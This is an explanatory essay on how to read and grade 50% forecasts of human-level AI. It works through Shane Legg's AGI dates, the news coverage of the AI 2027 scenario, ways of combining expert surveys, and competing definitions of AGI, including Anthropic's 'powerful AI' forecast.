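# Interpreting median forecasts for human-level AI once the forecast date passes

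## What a 50% date says and what it leaves open

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened. Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can do, often take this form, and some of the dates are now close. Such forecasts are hard to judge because the forecaster thought the event was as likely to happen by that date as not.

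Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), has for many years given 2028 as his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). His blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) already gives that year, though as an expected value and not as a 50% date. In October 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He predicted that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and that he would answer, "Come on, I said 50% chance." He repeated the figure in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), this time for what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

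"Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026) reported that Legg had raised his estimate to above 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. "Before 2028" ends a year earlier than "by 2028", if the remark about 2029 means that he took "by 2028" to mean the end of 2028. The new estimate puts his 50% date before the end of 2027.

If 2029 begins without AGI, Legg can correctly say that he gave this outcome an even chance in 2023. But any forecaster can say the same when a 50% date passes without the predicted event, so this answer is little help in judging the forecast until we know what else it claimed.

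### The curve behind the date

A 50% date is one point from a forecaster's probability distribution over arrival dates, whether or not the forecaster wrote the rest down. The distribution includes a probability for each year in which human-level AI might arrive and a probability that it never does, and these add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented, for an imaginary forecaster writing at the end of 2026.

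| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Chance of no arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% | 94% |
| 2028 | 10% | 16% | 84% |
| 2029 | 14% | 30% | 70% |
| 2030 | 12% | 42% | 58% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| 2032 | 6% | 56% | 44% |
| 2033–2040 | 14% | 70% | 30% |
| 2041–2100 | 12% | 82% | 18% |
| After 2100 | 8% | 90% | 10% |
| Never | 10% | – | – |

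The third column is a running total of the second. Plotted against time, it gives the cumulative curve, F(t), the chance that the event has happened by date t. This curve can never fall. The last column is the survival probability, S(t) = 1 − F(t), the chance that the event has not happened by date t.

The median is the first date at which F(t) reaches 50%, here the end of 2031. Other percentile dates are defined the same way. The 10% date falls during 2028, when the cumulative probability rises from 6% to 16%, and the 70% date is the end of 2040. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued over a forecast of this kind, a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, which does not determine the median. The modal year, meaning the most likely single year, is 2029 in the table, two years before the median. A newspaper could therefore report that this forecaster "expects" human-level AI in 2029 or in 2031,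 and could defend either date.

A median of 2031 leaves half the probability for later dates or "never", but it does not determine how that half is divided. This forecaster puts 20 points on the years after 2031 up to 2040, 12 on the following sixty years, 8 on the centuries after 2100 and 10 on "never". The median would be the same if all 50 points were on 2032 or all were on "never". A reader who takes "50% by 2031" to mean "2031, give or take a few years" is adding a claim that the forecaster did not make.

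If a forecast gives a 10% chance that human-level AI never arrives, the cumulative probability levels off at 90%, so the forecast has no 95% date. The average arrival date becomes infinite, however early the other 90% falls, while the median stays at the end of 2031. This is a good reason to summarise such a forecast by its median, but also to ask for other figures, because the median alone doesn't show the chance of "never".

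Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree widely about how likely human-level AI is by other dates. Suppose that at the end of 2026 both give a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2040. The first gives a 10% chance by the end of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2045. The second gives a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2120. The second forecast gives more reason to prepare urgently, since it puts as much probability on the next year as the first puts on the next nine. People are most likely to judge the forecasts at the end of 2040, but knowing only whether human-level AI has arrived by then cannot favour either one, because both gave it a 50% chance. Arrival in 2028, or no arrival by 2060, would count heavily against the first forecaster and hardly at all against the second.

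### What the forecaster may mean by 50%

So far, 50% has meant a probability. People who give a 50% date may mean different things by it, and the difference matters when someone tries to hold them to their forecast.

One way to read a 50% forecast is as the fair odds for a bet, so the forecaster should be willing to risk $100 to win $100 on either side. At Legg's newer figure of 65%, a fair bet on arrival risks $65 to win $35, since 0.65 × 35 equals 0.35 × 65. This reading discourages vagueness because a vague forecaster can lose money. But money may not be worth the same after human-level AI arrives as it would be without it. A forecaster who believes 50% but thinks a dollar will buy half as much happiness after arrival will want to win $200 for every $100 risked on arrival, and an onlooker who takes those odds at face value will infer a belief of 33%.

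The would-be bettors at Astral Codex Ten faced this problem and a second one. One commenter joked that a $1,000 stake might be worth less than ten bottlecaps by then. The bettors also needed an event they could check, and the candidate was AI replacing half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. But that requires AGI to arrive and then spread quickly, so a bet on it would test a different forecast. By one commenter's reckoning, the original claims gave it a 1 in 16 chance, compared with 1 in 4 for AGI alone.

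A 50% date can also express a frequency. If someone makes many forecasts at 50%, about half should come true, a property known as calibration. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology contrasts the weather forecasters Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied, who know how much they know, with the experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied, whose confidence listeners should discount. According to the essay, nobody can tell which kind an expert is unless the expert states their confidence explicitly and someone checks it against experience.

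Rain forecasts can be checked daily, but human-level AI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster's record has to come from their other predictions, which are often unusable. For example, Legg also predicted in his 2009 post that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, but he gave no probability, so this can't be counted among his 50% forecasts. The record would also need to be long, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent forecasts at 50% will see from 6 to 14 come true about 96% of the time.

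The remaining possibility is that "50%" means "I don't know". There is fairly good evidence that people use it this way. In earlier surveys that asked for the chances of rather unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, the answers showed a bump at 50 that seemed out of place. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies in which the bump appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves and vanished when they could choose from a scale with marked options. Their explanation was that some people write 50 for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. Interviews in which respondents thought aloud also supported this explanation, according to Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*.

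Later studies examined whether people who answer 50% mean it as a numerical probability. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, compared answers to the same questions with and without a marked scale. The results suggested that people who say 50 without meaning a numerical probability are liable to pick any number from 0 to 100 once they see the scale, in which case their 50 gave almost no information. In a survey of 1,020 people about their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, let respondents explain their answers. Those who had said 50% were more likely than others to explain that they had no idea or that no one can know the chances. De Bruin (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, found fewer 50s when the question asked for a percentage of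 a population instead of one person's risk, but a question about the arrival of human-level AI can't be rephrased that way.

The effect may be smaller than it first appears. The 2018 experiment randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch respondents to type a percentage or click on one of two versions of a line from 0 to 100. The share of answers at exactly 50% was 10 percentage points lower with the plain line than with typing. But the line recorded clicks to two decimal places, so a click at 50.2 didn't count as a 50. When answers were rounded to whole numbers, the difference was 4 points.

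The respondents were members of the public answering questions mostly about their health, and it is not obvious how much the result carries over to professional AI forecasters. That probably depends a good deal on how the forecaster reached the number. The bump can come from people who answer "fifty-fifty" when asked whether the event will happen by 2028, but not from people asked for the date at which the probability reaches 50%, because that question supplies the number. The simplest check is to ask about other dates. Someone who also answers "fifty-fifty" for 2035 and 2060 either means "I don't know" or holds the strange view that the event will happen by 2028 or almost certainly not for decades.

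Legg's 50% looks like a considered estimate rather than a way of saying he didn't know. The 2009 post gave a range of years as well as a central one, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he explained his reasoning, which he dated to about 2001. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would reward algorithms that could use more of both. He also expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train models on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. The move from 50% to 65% is also hard to explain unless the 50% was meant as a numerical estimate.

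### What is supposed to arrive

A 50% date applies to a particular event, and "human-level AI" can refer to several. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the term for AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, which leaves out physical work. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Legg's minimal AGI needs to do only what people can typically do. His "full AGI" would match the whole range of human cognition, including that of great physicists and composers, and he expects it three to six years after the minimal kind. The choice of definition alone can therefore shift a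 forecast by several years. Legg told Google DeepMind that people whose dates differ from his often mean something different by AGI, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

### What a judge has to settle

Someone grading a forecast when its date arrives has to start with the wording, checking which event the forecaster named, whether "by 2028" means by the first day of that year or the last, and whether the forecast carried a condition. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, but only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The grader then has to decide whether the event has happened, and by whose criteria. If it hasn't, the grader has to decide how much one miss at 50% should lower trust in the forecaster, given that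 a rival with the same median and a very different curve gave that miss the same chance. Other open questions are what the forecaster should now believe about the years ahead, how their other forecasts have turned out, and whether the original forecast contained any trace of the reason they may now offer for the miss.

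## Establishing which forecast was made

The year a judge sees is often not the forecaster's 50% date, because journalists and compilers of prediction lists shorten forecasts to a single year. A mean, a most likely year or a 10% date can each be reported as the year someone "predicted AGI". Before asking whether human-level AI has arrived, a judge should find the forecast's original wording and when it was made, then work out which summary statistic the year is. The judge should also check whose forecast it is and, if that person has built a computer model, whether the year is the model's output or the person's overall view.

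### The original wording and its date

In 2011 an interviewer asked Legg by what years he would put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10%, 50% and 90% if no global catastrophe halted progress, and he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. According to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he announced 50–50 odds of AGI by 2028 on his blog at the very end of 2011, but those odds come from the interview. His blog post of 31 December 2011 contained no 50% date. In it he left his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing crazy like a nuclear war happened.

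AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry in an online list of AI predictions, wrongly gives 2018 as Legg's predicted arrival year and counts the forecast as incorrect. His 10% date was 2018, so he thought it 90% likely that human-level AI would not have arrived by then. The entry also attributes to him a sentence about a modal estimate of around 2025, but that sentence is not in the interview it cites.

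The date of a statement matters because forecasters change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median year for AGI as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, and 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Some of the early entries are reconstructions. The 2070 figure is a guess based on his having given a 30% chance by 2040, and the 2030 figure comes from a remark about when a "point of no return" would happen, which need not be when AGI arrives.

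### Mean, mode and median

Legg's 2011 blog post gave only a mean and a mode, so a judge has to calculate the median to grade it as a median forecast. The mode is the most likely arrival date. The mean is the average arrival date, weighted by probability, so a long tail of late dates makes it later. Legg described this effect in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, where his mode was about 2025 but the probability he gave to the 2030s moved the mean to 2028. When a probability curve has one peak and a long tail of late dates, the median usually falls between the mode and the mean.

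For a log-normal distribution, we can work out exactly where. A waiting time is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the bell curve has centre μ and standard deviation σ, then:

- the median waiting time is e^μ
- the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2)
- the mode is e^(μ − σ²)

Squaring the mean and multiplying by the mode gives e^(2μ + σ² + μ − σ²). The σ² terms cancel and leave e^(3μ), which is the cube of the median. So median³ = mean² × mode.

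Legg's mean was 2028 and his mode 2025, which are 16 and 13 years from the start of 2012 if each date means the start of the year. The median is then (16² × 13)^(1/3) ≈ 14.9 years, or about the end of 2026. If the dates mean the middle of those years, the distances become 16.5 and 13.5 years and the median moves to mid-2027. Legg didn't say when the waiting time starts, but this makes almost no difference, since counting from 2000 also puts the median close to the end of 2026.

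The ratio of mean to mode also determines σ, here about 0.37, and σ determines the rest of the curve. If each year is read as the start of that year, the 10% date falls in 2021, the 90% date falls in early 2036, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is about 64%. The blog post's median is therefore about six months to two years earlier than the usually quoted "50% by 2028", depending on how one reads the years.

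The interview implies a much wider curve than the blog post. A log-normal that roughly fits the interview's three dates has a mode of about 2022 and a mean of about 2032. People probably confuse the two statements because 2028 is the median in the interview and the mean in the blog post.

| Legg's statement | What he gave | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post, December 2009 | Mode about 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 | Not stated |
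| Interview, 2011 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2028 |
| Blog post, 31 December 2011 | Log-normal, mean 2028, mode 2025 | End of 2026 to mid-2027, by calculation |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, October 2023 | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |

### The reporting of AI 2027

Newspapers made a similar mistake with a better-known forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, leading to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid climb past human ability. The title was easy to mistake for the date by which the authors expected AGI.

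When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander, one of its authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the project. The year 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, and other members of the team had later medians. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean roughly a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. He admitted that the team kept 2027 partly because it would be annoying to change. Eli Lifland, another author, said in August 2026 on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the timing had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

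In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been somewhat later. They wrote the note more than seven months after publication, so on its own it would be weak evidence of what they had believed. Alexander's post is much better evidence because he wrote it at the time.

The group then released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, put autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027" and superintelligence in 2034. It mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some authors had longer timelines, but it still compared the old modal year with a new figure that was not a modal year.

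In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that listed each newspaper's errors. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with the date the new model produces when every input is set to its median. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. All four had treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the default display used Lifland's inputs. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also changed the website to display Kokotajlo's inputs.

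Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 they were December 2030 and January 2035, so Kokotajlo's had moved later by two or three years and Lifland's by three or four. Someone who compared the Guardian's 2034 with the year in the scenario's title would infer a seven-year delay.

Voss (2026) repeated the error in October 2026, writing in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years are wrong, because his median was no longer 2027 by February 2025, and 2034 was the date newspapers gave for superintelligence.

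A writer can also restate a probability as a flat prediction a few lines later. In the notes to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Later in the notes, Patel writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", which means 2027. This may be a joke about the title of the *AI 2027* scenario, but a judge who saw only the second remark would grade Kokotajlo a year too early.

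### A model's output and the forecaster's own view

The newspapers' new figure was unusual because it was neither a mode nor a median. To get a median from a model with uncertain inputs, forecasters run it thousands of times with inputs drawn at random and take the middle arrival date. Running the model once, with every input at its median, can give a quite different date. Suppose AGI needs two separate advances, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. A single run with both at their medians gives 2030. But if the advances are independent, the chance of having both by 2030 is only 25%, so the median arrival date is later.

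Even a correctly calculated model median may not be what the forecaster believes. In April 2025 the group published two versions of a model, with medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete and other methods mostly gave later dates. He then added a year for the step from superhuman coder to AGI, which gave his 2031 forecast.

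Adding a fixed amount of time to the model's dates does not give Lifland's own forecasts. In January 2026 he expected the automation of coding about a year and a half later than the new model's date, but AGI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought progress after coding automation was too slow in the model.

A judge should grade the model's forecast and the person's forecast separately. If there is no superhuman coder when 2029 begins, the median dates from both versions of the 2025 model will have passed, but Lifland's own median date will not. That difference counts in his favour only if he stated his date before the outcome was known.

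### Dates from groups

When the forecaster is a group, the method used to combine its members' answers into one date affects what that date means. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what years respondents would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming no major disruption to science. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is a less demanding definition than the later surveys used. The median answer for the 50% date was 2040.

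The 2040 forecast is a median of medians. Each respondent gave the year by which they thought HLMI was 50% likely to exist, and 2040 was the middle answer. If 2041 begins without HLMI, about half of the respondents' dates will still be in the future, so it would be wrong to say that the experts as a whole had expected HLMI by 2040.

The 2040 figure also depends on who answered and how Müller and Bostrom handled extreme answers. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people at conferences on AGI, whose median was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The mean for all respondents was 2081 because a few people chose very late years from a menu that ran to 5000. Müller and Bostrom left out the seven people who answered "never" for the 50% date. Counting them as later than any year would move the median by only three or four places among the 170 ranked answers, so this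 probably made little difference. Leaving out the 28 "never" answers for the 90% date matters more.

Later surveys combined the answers differently. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and got three points on each respondent's cumulative probability curve. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points, averaged the probabilities for each year, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can differ from the median of medians. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 2030, 2040 and 2100, and give 60%, 50% and 4% chances of arrival by 2040. The median of medians is 2040, but the average probability by then is only 38%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% after 2040.

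*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) used the 2023 round of the survey to test how much these choices matter. The curve fitting distorted some individual answers badly. The standard method fitted a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so often cannot pass through three given points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that matched every point, the combined forecast barely changed.

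The choice between mean and median matters much more. If five respondents give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% for the same year, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. In the survey, the mean probability was higher than the median for early years, because a minority was confident of early arrival, and lower for late years, because a minority remained doubtful. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and said he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

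Averaging the years themselves gives a useless figure. When respondents were asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years.

### The wording of the question

The same population of researchers can give very different dates depending on how they are asked. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire has two forms of the question about HLMI, in the stricter sense that covers every task. One asks in how many years the respondent expects the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other asks how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent sees only one form.

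The two forms produce different forecasts, even though both ask for points on the same curve and should agree apart from chance differences between the two halves of the sample. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer to "when is there a 50% chance?" was 40 years, but the median answer to "what is the chance in 40 years?" was 30%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap remained in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Forecasts reached 50% after 17 years when people gave years for fixed probabilities, and after 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

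Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. Some respondents said when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others said when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. These are the years in which the averaged curves reach 50%:

| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
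| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If anything, the automation of all occupations should be forecast to come before HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The gap is extreme in some of the raw answers. In 2016 the median chance of HLMI within twenty years was 10%, while the median for automating all occupations in that time was 0.01%.

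Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the tasks and occupations questions differed, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. People answering about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

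Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and one gave both dates. He treated the two questions as versions of one and pooled the answers with equal weight. Together with his use of medians, this gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original figures for tasks alone were 2031, 2047 and 2110. He advises against quoting only the 50% year, partly because respondents disagree so much. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%.

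### Which date to use

A judge grading a person should use the date by which that person gave the event a 50% chance. For Legg this is 2028, which he gave in the 2011 interview and repeated in 2023. A judge grading the December 2011 blog post should instead use the calculated date and show the calculation. For the April 2025 forecasts, the dates are 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. If 2028 begins without AGI, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about its year, but neither man's median will have passed. If the record contains only a modal year or a scenario, there is no median forecast to grade.

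For a survey, the best choice is usually the published combined date for the exact event in the question. In the 2023 survey, that date is 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Adamczewski's 2073 may well be a better summary of what researchers thought, but it pools two questions and rests partly on a choice he was unsure about. Choosing the date before the outcome is known matters more, because a judge who can choose afterwards among 2040 and 2057 (the results of the two question forms), 2047, 2073 and 2116 can make the same researchers look right or wrong.

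The judge should still report the 2040 and 2057 figures alongside 2047. When Grace and colleagues designed the 2016 survey, they found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form of question leads to more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two.

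## Deciding whether human-level AI arrived by the date

Once the wording and date of a forecast are clear, the judge has to decide whether the event has happened. This problem already applies to Legg's blog post of 31 December 2011, whose calculated median falls between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027. Some prominent people in the industry say AGI is here, while others think it is years away. Much of their disagreement is about what the term means.

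### The definitions side by side

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its definition of AGI, given in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), sets numerical thresholds for skill and cost. The AI Futures Project forecasts top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasting website Metaculus uses lists of tests, one for a "weakly general" AI system and a harder one for a "general" system.

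| Definition | What the AI has to do | What would settle it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | No remaining task that people do better or more cheaply | Not reached |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, on the same terms, using machines that *could* be built | Strong evidence that such machines are feasible for every occupation | Not shown |
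| Legg's minimal AGI | The cognitive things people can typically do | Success on a broad set of tests, then a long search that finds no weak point | Not shown |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as top human experts | Comparisons with leading experts in many fields | Not reached |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional and for at most five times the cost of human labour | Agreement by more than half the panel that such a system is on sale | Not reached |
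| Metaculus, weakly general | Conversation, ambiguous sentences, school mathematics and a video game | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developer | Open in mid-2026 |
| Metaculus, general | A long Turing test, assembly of a model car, expert knowledge and programming | A demonstration, a developer's statement or a vote by three people | Open in mid-2026 |

HLMI is the easiest of these to rule out, because it takes only one task that people still do better or more cheaply. Running a small business may be one such task. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, looked at experiments, including some in which AI managed a real café and a real shop, and concluded that AI still struggled with this sort of messy work. The occupations version is harder to rule out, because it may be possible to build a machine for a job even if today's AI fails at it.

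Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The AI first has to pass tests of all the cognitive tasks people typically perform. Teams of people with full access to the system then search for weak points for months and have to find none. Legg evidently doesn't think any AI has passed this test, since he was reported in November 2026 as giving a 65% chance that minimal AGI would arrive before 2028.

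LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, but this date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the 50% date is the later year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two puts that date at about 2057. This is a rough figure, since each number is a separate median across experts. A footnote in the same post also describes a stricter event, a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, but a judge should use the thresholds in the question itself.

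The Metaculus tests are more concrete, but they can give odd results. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the easier question. A single system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences
- reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics
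- explore all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The mathematics should be easy for current models. But the question requires the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams, and data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more. A very capable system could therefore fail because of its training data rather than its ability.

Barnett (2020) wrote the harder question, and a copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists the criteria in full. They include assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, so an AI could prove famous theorems and still fail because it lacked robotic skill. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the median for this question moved from October 2033 to November 2030, while the median for the easier one stayed at about August or September 2027.

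### The claim that AGI is already here

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) noted that OpenAI had made no official declaration, and interpreted Brockman's remarks as a claim about how people will look back on this period.

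Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a better argument in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), where he separates how general an AI is from how good it is. The first large language models were general but not very good, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it for. If he is right, AGI arrived with language models several years ago.

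Astra's results give this side some support. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

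On the other side, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, found that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thought it lacked a creative spark. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten demanding tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and that perhaps no system had solved any. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

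Reliability seems to me the strongest objection for anyone judging forecasts about work.

 

Wiblin reports a rule of thumb used at METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. Under this rule, when tasks are of a length that a model completes half the time, the model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. An employer would still need people for the tasks it never completes.

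Every definition in the table requires a level of performance as well as generality. Agüera y Arcas may well be right that AI became general years ago, but that doesn't settle any of those forecasts.

The choice of definition can change the verdict on a forecast that left the term undefined. Suppose a judge grades Legg's 2011 blog post at the end of 2026, using the earlier reading of its median. In Agüera y Arcas's sense of AGI, the event happened before the date, so the forecast was a hit, but by LEAP's definition it was a miss. The judge should look for what Legg meant at the time and, if that remains unclear, report both verdicts.

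### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

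Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, turned this description into something people could check, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote research work at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
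- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This test is generous, because the forecast wouldn't be clearly false if AI could automate AI research but not ordinary office work.

Greenblatt also had to guess what probability Anthropic attached to its forecast. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its post, but in its formal submission to the government it wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed the company meant about 50%, so anyone who grades this as a median forecast relies on his assumption.

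His own estimate in late 2025 was about 6%. METR's trend suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 16 hours, and about 80% of the time on tasks that take 3 hours. This was far from automating research engineering, and he thought powerful AI might come one to four years after that.

To get evidence before the deadline, Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. On that path, by June 2026 AI would make engineers at AI companies almost three times as fast and would usually succeed at tasks that take an employee two weeks. But he expected that by December 2026 AI would make engineers 1.75 times as fast and handle tasks that take nearly a day.

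Progress was faster than he expected but apparently too slow for Anthropic's date. In May 2026 METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% reliability, a level expected on trend at the end of the year. By July, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to estimate performance on engineering inside AI companies, which gives 6 to 12 hours, or roughly a working day. Two weeks is about 80 working hours, roughly 7 to 13 times as long.

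The speed-up is harder to judge. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about four times, which would pass the June checkpoint. The AI Futures Project suspected that the staff were overestimating, and Kokotajlo's own figure was two times.

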